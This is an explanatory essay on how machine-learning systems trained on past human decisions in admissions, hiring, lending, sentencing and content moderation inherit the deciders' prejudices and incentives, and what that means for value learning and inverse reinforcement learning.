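# What AI systems learn from past human decisions: inherited prejudice, private interest and the inference of values

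## Past decisions as training data, and the idea of learning values from behaviour

Banks, courts, universities, employers and social media companies make many decisions about people and keep records of those decisions. Engineers can use the records to train a machine-learning model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Such a model may rank job applicants, score borrowers or flag posts for removal. The people who made the original decisions had prejudices and made mistakes, and some stood to gain from deciding one way. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have studied for years how much of this ends up in the model.

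Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so several researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have proposed that a machine should infer it from evidence about people, including their behaviour. This proposal is called value learning. Lending and hiring files are a small, well-documented sample of that behaviour. A method that cannot separate a loan officer's good judgement from her dislike of certain customers would probably have trouble with other human behaviour too.

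### From a file of cases to a training set

A bank's file of past loan applications might have one row per application, with columns for income, debts, years in the current job, postcode, the loan officer's decision and, if the bank made the loan, whether the borrower repaid. To build a model, an engineer chooses some columns as inputs (the features) and one column for the model to predict (the label, or training target). A fitting procedure then adjusts the model until its predictions are close to the label across the old rows. For a new application, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the bank chooses a cut-off that turns the number into a yes or a no.

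*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that used its admission files to train a selection system in the 1980s. The files recorded the characteristics of earlier applicants and whether staff had admitted them. The system reproduced the staff's way of selecting, including their bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Nobody had to instruct it to treat women worse, because the bias was already in the admission decisions used as labels.

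A loan file can contain both decision labels, which record what a person decided ("approved" or "rejected"), and outcome labels, which record what happened afterwards ("repaid" or "defaulted"). The same software will train on either. A model that predicts the decision label estimates what the loan officer would have done, while a model that predicts the outcome label estimates whether the borrower will repay. The two estimates differ wherever the officer was wrong or unfair.

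Every row has a decision label, but many lack an outcome label because the bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) list several cases: police learn whether a pedestrian carries contraband only if they search him, and a firm learns how productive an applicant is only if it hires her. They also note that developers of hiring tools commonly train on the decision. One reason may be that the decision label is never missing.

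Some labels that look like outcomes are partly the result of decisions. The number of recorded crimes, for example, depends partly on where police choose to look. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a neighbourhood with average crime where police pay extra attention. They record more crime there than elsewhere, and the higher figures then seem to justify sending even more police.

### Copying the choice, or working out the aim

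An engineer who has only the decisions can use them in two ways. The first is imitation, which means training a model to predict or repeat the decisions. Roboticists call its simplest form behavioural cloning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes this as fitting a policy, a rule that says what to do in each situation, to the data by supervised learning. The second is reward inference, which means working out from the behaviour what the person is trying to achieve.

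The best-known method of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each situation by how good it is, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Ng and Russell instead started from the behaviour, assumed it was optimal, and looked for a reward function that would make it so.

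Inferring the values behind decisions is harder than copying the decisions, but the values can still guide choices when circumstances change. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) uses the example of driving and quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Writing a reward by hand would mean deciding exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates such weights from recordings of human drivers. Lending is similar. If interest rates double, a model that copies a loan officer goes on approving the sort of applicant she used to approve, whereas someone who knew her aims could work out whom to approve under the new rates.

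The difficulty was plain from the start. Suppose there are finitely many situations, and number the actions so that the observed agent always takes action 1. Let *r* be the list of rewards, P₁ and Pₐ the tables of probabilities for where action 1 and some other action *a* lead, and γ a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. Ng and Russell proved that the agent's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action *a*,

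(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹ r gives the total discounted reward from each situation onwards if the agent keeps to action 1. The inequality therefore requires that action 1 always lead somewhere at least as good, on average, as any alternative. If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. They proposed choosing from that set a reward that separates the chosen action from the next best one as widely as possible, with a preference for small rewards. This is a sensible way to break the tie, though nothing guarantees that the reward with the widest gap is what the person cared about. A 2026 textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". It gets worse if the person may also make mistakes,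 because choices alone then determine neither the aims nor the errors.

Reward inference can also reduce to imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a standard version in which the person acts with some randomness. They prove that if the reward is allowed to be a rescaled logarithm of the probability of each action, then fitting the reward and fitting the policy are the same optimisation. For the loan officer, such a reward would mean only that she values approving these applicants to the degree that she tends to approve them, which adds nothing to the record of her decisions. Anything reward inference adds to imitation must come from limits on the form of the reward. Abbeel and Ng, for instance, assume in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the expert maximises a weighted sum of features the designer already knows.

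The term "imitation learning" has a broad and a narrow sense. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses the broad one, counting inverse reinforcement learning as a kind of imitation learning because both start from demonstrations. The narrow sense, which covers only repeating the decision, is the useful one for asking what a system has learned about a person's aims.

### The hope that machines can learn preferences from behaviour

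Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-inventor of the method, later made it part of a proposal for safe AI. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, he imagined a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and so learns something about how desirable coffee is in some circumstances. He conceded that people are "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", but he was optimistic partly because there is so much data about human actions and about people's attitudes to those actions. The second kind of data matters for decision records, because a system with the complaints and court rulings as well as the approvals has more to learn from than a system with the approvals alone.

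By the time of his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell had developed the idea into three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) treated learning a person's values as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The game was designed to fix two problems they found in simply watching people and adopting the inferred reward. First, a robot that adopts its owner's desire for coffee would want coffee itself, when it should fetch coffee for its owner. Second, the older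 method assumes the human acts as if nobody were watching, and such behaviour can be a poor lesson for the robot.

In their example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she barely prefers paperclips. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that began by treating every θ as equally likely now concludes only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She would have done better to make one of each, losing 0.04, provided the robot took this as a sign that she was nearly indifferent.

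In continuing work on these assistance games, as researchers now call them, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round. But the games work because the human and the machine interact, and old decision files don't allow that. A loan officer who filled in forms years before anyone thought of training a model on them was not trying to teach it, and the model cannot ask her what she meant.

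Russell compares his robot with an employee, who needs incentives from an employer, and says the robot differs because it has no interests to pursue. That may be true of the robot, but the person whose behaviour it studies is often an employee with interests of her own. Russell also does not think every human preference is fit to serve. He lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him asking what robots should learn "from humans who enjoy the suffering of others".

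### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much a machine must learn about human values depends on what it is for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes two ends of a spectrum in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might take steps that the person would never have chosen, because it judges that those steps serve what the person really wants. In narrow value learning, the system learns the aims of a particular task, such as making an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. Some later writers use "narrow" for any method that produces the wanted behaviour in one domain, including plain copying, but Christiano's sense requires the system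 to learn aims.

He thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants. The system would also have to extend its conclusions to matters nobody has faced, such as technologies that do not exist yet. The narrow version is more tractable, but he grants that a machine that plans much better than people will need guidance on plans no human would have thought of. Still, he thinks narrow learning may reach further than it seems to. People have some fairly clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they use, and a machine could learn and pursue these. It could also help people deliberate about the larger questions with fewer errors. He admits that researchers do not yet understand the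 relationship between the two versions well.

Decisions in hiring, lending, sentencing and content moderation are narrow tasks, and they make unusually good tests of what AI systems learn from past human decisions. They have real consequences. Katyal writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that an algorithm's mistake can be ruinous, particularly for less wealthy people, who can lose employment, housing or credit. Amazon's recruiting model, which marked women down, is the standard cautionary example. Records of these decisions exist, and some are very large. Rambachan and Roth use data on New York City's stop-and-frisk programme that cover over 4 million stops from 2008 to 2013, with the result of each search. In some cases the outcome is known later, so an analyst can compare it with the decision, although this is seldom possible for a content moderator's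 removals. Researchers have also studied the prejudices of the people making the decisions, at least since Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and their incentives, such as a judge's wish for re-election.

### A loan officer's rule

Suppose a loan officer approves an application when

p + noise ≥ c + τR − κB

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay, and c = 0.60 is the bar for approval. R is 1 if the applicant belongs to group R, which she disfavours, and 0 otherwise; τ = 0.10 is how much she raises the bar for that group. B is 1 if the loan earns her a commission and 0 otherwise; κ = 0.05 is how much she lowers the bar when it does. The form of the rule comes from Rambachan and Roth, whose decider compares a predicted outcome with a cost, asks more of a disfavoured group and, in one variant, makes random errors. Their model has no commission.

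The bar of 0.60 would suit a bank that loses one and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, because at p = 0.60 the expected gain (0.6 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 1.5). The legitimate value in this example, meaning an aim the decision properly serves, is lending to people who are likely enough to repay. People can disagree about who should decide what is legitimate, and a regulator might find 0.60 too strict for first-time borrowers.

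τ stands for prejudice, a willingness to treat a group worse than the case merits, which economists call taste-based discrimination. κ stands for private interest, a gain to the decider that is not part of the decision's stated purpose. Leaving noise aside, the decider applies four different thresholds.

| Applicant | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Outside group R | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
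| In group R | 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.60 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

The officer approves someone outside group R with p = 0.57 only if the loan carries a commission. The same is true of a member of group R with p = 0.67, whom an unprejudiced officer would approve without one. For group R, a commission therefore offsets half the effect of her prejudice. Commissions can also hide that prejudice. If every loan to group R carried a commission and no other loan did, her bars would be 0.65 for group R and 0.60 for everyone else, and an analyst without the commission data would estimate her prejudice at 0.05, half its true size.

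Noise is random variation in her decisions on similar cases. She approves an applicant at 0.62 on Monday, then turns down an identical one on Friday because the noise is −0.04. Such errors tend to cancel out over many similar cases. Methods of reward inference often allow for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, describe versions in which the person is "noisily expert", meaning more likely to choose an option the better it is, so costly mistakes are rare. This allowance does not cover errors that always run in the same direction.

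A mistaken belief, meaning a wrong estimate of a person's or group's prospects, is such an error, and it has no symbol of its own in the rule because it is part of p. For example, a colleague with τ = 0 bears group R no ill will but may wrongly think its members ten percentage points less likely to repay than they are. If an applicant's true chance of repaying is q, her estimate is q − 0.10. On a loan without commission she approves when q − 0.10 ≥ 0.60, that is, when q ≥ 0.70. The prejudiced officer estimates the chances correctly but also demands 0.70 of group R, so apart from noise the two would leave identical records.

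Rambachan and Roth treat the prejudiced loan officer and her mistaken colleague as one type, because their taste-based discriminator acts as if the payoff differed by group, whether because of preferences, costs or misperceptions. That is good enough for studying what a prediction model does with the data. But a system that has to learn what a loan officer wants needs to tell the two apart, because accurate repayment figures would change the mistaken colleague's decisions but not the prejudiced officer's.

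## Systems built from past admissions, hiring, lending, sentencing and moderation decisions

The prejudiced loan officer and her mistaken colleague are invented, but several organisations have built systems from decisions like theirs. The evidence about bias in those systems varies greatly. An official inquiry found that one London medical school had discriminated, and the school accepted the finding. The account of Amazon's recruiting tool, a far more famous case, rests on what five unnamed people told a reporter. No one seems to have published a test of bias for a sentencing tool used in Malaysian courts.

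### Two admissions systems

The British medical school that copied its staff's decisions into a computer was St George's Hospital Medical School in London. It had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose the interviewees, hoping to save his colleagues work and to remove inconsistencies between them. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describe how he studied the way staff made their choices and kept modifying the program. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the gradings of the selection panel, and by 1982 the computer did all the initial selection. (The AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about harm from AI, reprints the editorial with the date 1998, which is ten years too late.)

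Franglen wrote the panel's bias into the program himself, whereas a modern model might pick it up unaided. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) explains that he gave negative weights to "female" and "non-Caucasian" so that the program's choices would resemble the earlier human ones. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The paper quotes the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated, as saying that "the program aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors". A fitting procedure can now set such weights in seconds, and it would probably have arrived at similar ones, because they brought the scores closer to the panel's.

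Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered the program's bias by accident. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an office in November 1986 where a junior administrator, William Evans, was putting application forms through the program. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and the applicant would have got an interview with the first score but not the second. This was a clean test for bias because only those two entries had changed. Collier could run it because sex and race were explicit inputs to the program.

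According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep them confidential. When Collier told Franglen that the program had to stop, Franglen replied that it "used to be worse."

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission, which published its findings in February 1988. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The Commission chose not to serve a formal notice on the school. The school offered places to three applicants it had turned down. Lowry and Macpherson write that St George's may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. Sixty would be a large number for a school that interviewed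 only about 500.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Collier was a party to the dispute and wrote his account 34 years later, so the exact scores depend on his memory, and 60 is an upper figure. But the main finding does not depend on him, because the Commission could read the negative weights itself and the school did not contest what they meant.

Nobody could tell from the weights why the panel had marked these applicants down. Lowry and Macpherson discuss two excuses that people gave for discrimination in medicine generally: women might want time off for their families, and some overseas doctors did not speak English well enough. They reject the second for St George's, because everyone who applied on the British form would have had a good command of English. But a panel member who wrongly believed that some of these applicants spoke poor English would have left the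 same record as a prejudiced one, like the mistaken loan officer, and Franglen would have had to enter the same weight in either case.

St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. Students with non-European-sounding names made up 12% of its intake, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this worrying because it raised the question of what was happening at other schools. They add that such percentages prove little without the share among applicants, which nobody had collected. Collier, replying to a reader of his account, said St George's differed from other schools because the part played by racist people there "was quantified". Panels at other schools may have had worse habits, but nobody had measured them in a way that an inquiry could check.

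About thirty years after Franglen, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin did much the same thing with machine learning. Its system, GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), sorted applications to the PhD programme. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013, *GRADE*) trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, with the committee's decision to admit or reject as the label, so it estimated how likely the committee was to admit a new applicant. It turned that probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale human reviewers used, and listed the two strongest and two weakest points of each file.

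The inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities, research area, preferred supervisor and the wording of recommendation letters, which Waters and Miikkulainen compressed into 50 numbers per applicant. They left out publications and awards because they had no reliable way to extract them. Two of the inputs came from the department's own opinions. One was the faculty's sorting of universities into "elite", "good" and "other", and the other was how often the committee had previously admitted each university's graduates. Applicants had attended 714 institutions, so many of these can have appeared only once or twice in four years. For those, the formula adjusted the admission rate towards the average for all rarely seen institutions. An applicant from a college the committee had never heard of was therefore assessed partly on the admission record of other obscure colleges.

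In 2013 the department used GRADE to decide how much faculty time each application got. Of 588 new applications, 27 scored above 4.4 and 413 scored 3.83 or less. For these 440, a reviewer only had to check whether the score looked right. The 148 in between got a full review. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the whole process took 145 hours of faculty time, 74% less than the roughly 549 hours the old process would have taken.

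GRADE predicted the committee's decision correctly for 87.1% of applicants. Its developers point out that a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time, because the committee admitted only 92 people. The difference is about 16 applicants. GRADE was much better at identifying applicants with little chance of admission. It could pick out around half of the people the committee would reject while rejecting almost no one the committee would admit. The 87.1% is also not an independent check, because GRADE influenced some of the decisions it was predicting. In 2013 the reviewers could see its scores, and when a reviewer agreed with a score and entered none of their own, the committee ranked the file by GRADE's score.

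A past admission decision can reflect more than the committee's view of an applicant's ability. In the trained model, applicants in machine learning, artificial intelligence and robotics had a lower predicted chance of admission. Waters and Miikkulainen explain that the department received many well-qualified applicants in those areas. The committee also considered how many students the faculty wanted in each area. The low weight on these subjects therefore reflected a shortage of places rather than doubts about ability, but it lowered a score that reviewers read as a measure of the applicant's quality.

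The developers did test for bias. They added gender, ethnicity and national origin to the inputs, and the fitting procedure gave all three a weight of zero. They concluded that the department admitted people on academic merit. How much the zeros prove depends on how GRADE chose its weights. It looked for the weights *w* that made the following total as small as possible:

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

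Here xᵢ is the list of features for applicant *i*, and yᵢ is +1 for an admission and −1 for a rejection. The first sum measures how badly the model fits the past decisions. The second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight, so features that help only a little get a weight of zero. GRADE kept 58 of its 427 features. Suppose gender enters as a column with 1 for women and 0 for everyone else. Under this formula, the column gets a weight of zero whenever the number of women the committee admitted differs by no more than λ from the number the rest of the model predicts. If λ were 5, the committee could have admitted five fewer women over four years than their files warranted, and the weight would still be zero.

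"The rest of the model" also includes the universities and the letters. If the committee undervalued graduates of women's colleges, the model would already predict few admissions from those colleges, and gender would add nothing to the prediction. The test would still very likely have caught bias like that at St George's, where the panel marked down women and minorities independently of their academic record.

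Few people outside the department had heard of GRADE until Waters and Miikkulainen agreed to give an online talk to physicists at the University of Maryland. On 30 November 2020, the day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in plasma physics, posted a widely shared criticism on Twitter. During the talk, the department tweeted that it was aware of "the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems like GRADE" and had phased the system out for that reason. A university spokesperson then gave a different reason in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020), saying the department had stopped using GRADE early that year because changes in the data and software had made it hard to maintain.

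Neither explanation was based on a measurement. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed that he was surprised to see no effort to audit how scores differed across demographic groups. Critics suspected that GRADE undervalued women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that it learned from the different words referees use for men and women. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them publicly. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as they could measure, "the process did not add biases". Lowry and Macpherson had said much the same of Franglen's program, which they said introduced no new bias but reflected the bias already there. A system can add no bias of its own and still reproduce every bias of the committee it imitates.

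Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, told Inside Higher Ed that he can check whether a classifier trained to recognise dogs has found dogs, but that for decisions about people "there's no obvious correct answer". He also doubted that human review would help much, because a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently. Waters and Miikkulainen had expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions were added to the training data. If Rolston is right about reviewers, GRADE's own scores would have influenced those later decisions.

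### A hiring tool and a student lender

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters on software that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to around a dozen people, built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common skills such as knowing a programming language, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

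Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates by sex in other ways. The same risk applies to any model trained to predict decisions. By the start of 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project. One source said that Amazon kept a stripped-down version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity.

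This case does not prove that a hiring model inherits the prejudice of recruiters, though people often cite it as proof. Dastin's information came from five people who spoke on condition of anonymity, and no outsider has published the models or the data. His sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on its rankings. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the sources described the results as almost random. If so, the models cannot have been a good copy of anyone's judgement, prejudiced or otherwise.

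Dastin's account also doesn't specify the training label. He writes that Amazon trained the models on patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, most of which came from men, but he does not say that the models learned from who got hired. Whether they did greatly affects what can be inferred about Amazon's recruiters from the penalty on "women's".

Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply, that half the women's résumés contain the word "women's", and that recruiters hire exactly 20% of each sex. The word then appears on 50 of the 1,000 résumés and on 10 of the 200 résumés of people hired, which is 5% in both cases. This gives a model that predicts hiring no basis for penalising the word, however few women applied. If such a model did learn a penalty, the likely explanation would be that recruiters had been hiring women less often than men with similar résumés. But a model that scored people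 by how closely they resembled the typical past applicant would count the word against a candidate even if recruiters had been perfectly fair, because 95% of résumés lack it. Dastin's report is consistent with both explanations, so the penalty may reflect prejudice or only the fact that most applicants were men.

The public documents on Earnest Operations, an American student-loan company, are detailed, but they contain allegations rather than established findings. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) accused the company of "training its models based on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". The accusation appears to describe models trained on decision labels, but in the settlement itself, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest denies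 the allegations and states that signing is no admission.

Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. People chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. The state's complaint about this model concerns the choice of inputs, or "arbitrary, discretionary human selections on particular variables". Human judgement entered the scorecard through its design, and the settlement does not describe any past approvals that the model learned to copy.

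The state does allege copying in a later model, for new student loans. It says Earnest designed this model, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018 underwriters making those decisions could in practice override the scorecard on both approvals and prices, although written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions. An underwriter could offer someone with a job at a top law firm a better rate than the score indicated. Sometimes two applicants with similar finances got different results. Employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages, and Earnest had no set way of recording overrides. If the allegation is true, the later model learned from a mixture of the scorecard's output and underwriters' undocumented exceptions to it.

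The state links racial disparity to a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. The US Department of Education publishes the rate, and Earnest's refinancing model used it until September 2017. The state alleges that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, but the settlement gives no figures for the gap. The variable reflects borrowers' behaviour rather than underwriters' preferences. *Disparate Impact Lives*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Hastings, treats the claim as an established legal theory with a new element, AI. The most serious allegation about race at Earnest therefore does not involve copying past decisions. Nobody has published a measurement of such copying, and the state also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for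 one group whatever the intention.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the Cohort Default Rate and any ranking of schools, and must run fair-lending tests every year. It must also record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction, the decision, the price and, where it made the loan, the history of default. An examiner could use these records to compare the model's predictions with the company's decisions and with what borrowers did, but could not check the predictions against repayment for applicants whom Earnest turned down.

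### Sentences and deleted comments

Nothing that happens after a criminal sentence reveals what the right sentence was, so there is not even a partial outcome to compare with the decision. Malaysia nevertheless has a tool that recommends sentences based on past ones. The judiciary developed it with Sarawak Information Systems, a state-owned company, and a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020. At that point it covered two offences, drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). Officials wanted more consistent sentences. Abang Iskandar, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told Liew, in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, that judges had sometimes given different sentences for similar offences.

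The company trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019. Abang Iskandar said that it took account of employment, age, marital status, nationality, gender and past acquittals. Past acquittals are an odd input, since an acquittal means that a court did not find the person guilty. In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the system to lower courts across Peninsular Malaysia, where the inputs include prior criminal record and, for drug offences, the quantity of drugs. AI Atlas' *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), an Oxford University guide, explains that the recommended range still came from comparable cases in Sabah and Sarawak. Magistrates elsewhere in the country were therefore shown a range based on how judges in those two Borneo states had sentenced.

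The only thing anyone has measured is how often judges followed the tool's advice. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think-tank, analysed cases from the pilot and found that judges did so in a third of them. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that some judges gave lower sentences than the tool suggested because of mitigating factors, and others gave higher ones because the suggested sentence would not deter enough. Supporters of the tool can fairly take these departures as a sign that judges kept their independence. They also suggest that the tool was a mediocre copy of the judges it learned from, though that depends on how closely a sentence had to match the suggestion to count as following it.

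Lawyers worried about the cases in which judges followed the tool. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, thought its recommendation for a minor drug charge was too harsh, and appealed when the judge followed it. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran, and he feared that young magistrates would accept its advice without question. AI Atlas describes another case, in which the trial court imposed a harsher sentence than the tool recommended and an appeal court then reduced it without explaining why.

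The company said it had removed the "race" variable in response to concerns about bias. The Khazanah institute called such measures valuable but not enough to make the system perfect, and considered five years of data rather limited. AI Atlas, Chandran and Liew describe the system, but none reports a test of whether it recommends different sentences for different kinds of people in similar cases.

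Such a test would be easy to run because nationality and gender are inputs. Someone could enter the same case twice with one field changed, as Collier did, and compare the results. It would be worth doing because the tool's purpose does not protect against bias. Fitting a model to several years of sentences evens out differences between lenient and severe judges, but it keeps whatever the judges had in common. If most of them gave foreigners longer terms for the same offence, the tool would recommend longer terms for foreigners too, and more consistently than the judges had.

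Social media companies and their volunteers make simpler decisions, and far more of them. Reddit has thousands of communities, called subreddits, each with moderators who can remove comments. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits removed over ten months. They found that some norms hold across most of Reddit, but that norms can also differ greatly between communities.

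*Crossmod* (2019) uses removals of this kind as decision labels. Its design followed interviews with 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the shortcomings of their existing automated tools. The system combines several classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, and uses a large body of past decisions from many communities to help moderators in each one. It was tested in a controlled environment that simulated live conversations from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers. Pooling decisions lets a small community benefit from the experience of others, but the system may also flag a comment in one subreddit because moderators elsewhere removed similar comments. This does no harm where the communities share a norm, though Chandrasekharan and colleagues' findings imply that they often do not.

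For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), researchers trained classifiers on removed comments from the 100 most popular subreddits and a matching set that moderators had left up. The classifiers caught 99 of every 100 comments that broke the shared norms (a recall of 0.99). A classifier can achieve that by flagging far too much, so the researchers paid crowd workers to label a sample of the flagged comments. This is more checking than most systems trained on past decisions get, because the crowd workers had not made the original removals.

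This check tests whether a comment breaks a norm, so it can miss a moderator's bias. A moderator may see two equally rude comments and delete only the one by the user whose politics or dialect she dislikes. Crowd workers who saw the deleted comment would agree that it was rude. To find the bias, someone would have to compare removal rates for similar comments by different kinds of users, which neither a recall figure nor a trial on simulated conversations does.

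Moderation labels have a further defect that loan and admissions files mostly lack. A bank decides on every application, but a moderator never sees most comments. If a comment stayed up, the record doesn't show whether she approved it or missed it. A model that treats every surviving comment as approved will therefore learn to allow some comments that she would have removed.

The record of a removal also doesn't include the reason for it. *Crossmod* and similar tools start from the fact that a comment was removed, which could mean that it was hateful, off-topic or merely annoying to the moderator on duty. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) tried to supply the missing reasons. It aimed to "mimic the actions taken by moderators", but the researchers thought a label of violation or no violation was too crude for that. They automatically sorted the removed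 comments by the type of violation each seemed to represent, and proposed to train on those types. The types are still guesses that a program made from the text of the comments after they were removed. If a moderator deleted a rude comment for its politics but would have kept an equally rude one from a friend, the moderator would still appear in the data as someone who removes rude comments.

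## Training a model to predict the decision

GRADE estimated how likely an admissions committee was to admit a new applicant. Every model trained on decision labels makes this kind of estimate. To model the prejudiced loan officer's decisions, an engineer starts with a set of recorded features, which statisticians write as X. Suppose X is an income of £30,000, no debts and three years in the same job. If the officer approved 70 of the 100 past applicants with these features, the model estimates that the next such applicant has a 0.70 chance of approval. Few files contain 100 people with identical records, so in practice the fitting procedure also uses the records of similar applicants.

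The officer treated these 100 people differently because she knew things that nobody wrote down, such as how convincingly an applicant explained a gap in his employment. Her estimate of the chance of repayment, p, therefore varies among people the model cannot tell apart. Ignoring noise, the model's 0.70 is the share of them whose p exceeded her threshold.

### Why the model inherits the bias

Suppose that for some X her estimates are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90, both inside and outside group R, and that no commission is involved. Her bar is 0.60 outside group R, so three-quarters of those applicants clear it and the model estimates 0.75. Her bar is 0.70 for group R, so half clear it and the model estimates 0.50. If her prejudice τ were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the bar for group R would be 0.80 and the estimate would fall to 0.25, even though the applicants are equally good in all three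 cases.

The result does not depend on the even spread. For a member of group R with features X, the model estimates

P(p ≥ c + τ | X, R = 1)

which is the probability that p reaches the raised bar. Anyone who clears a bar of 0.80 also clears one of 0.70. Raising τ therefore never adds anyone to the approved, and it removes everyone who lies between the two bars. The estimate falls, or stays where it is if nobody lies between them. Random noise changes nothing, because the argument holds for each value of the noise and so holds on average. This is bias inheritance: the more biased the decider against a group, the worse the model treats that group.

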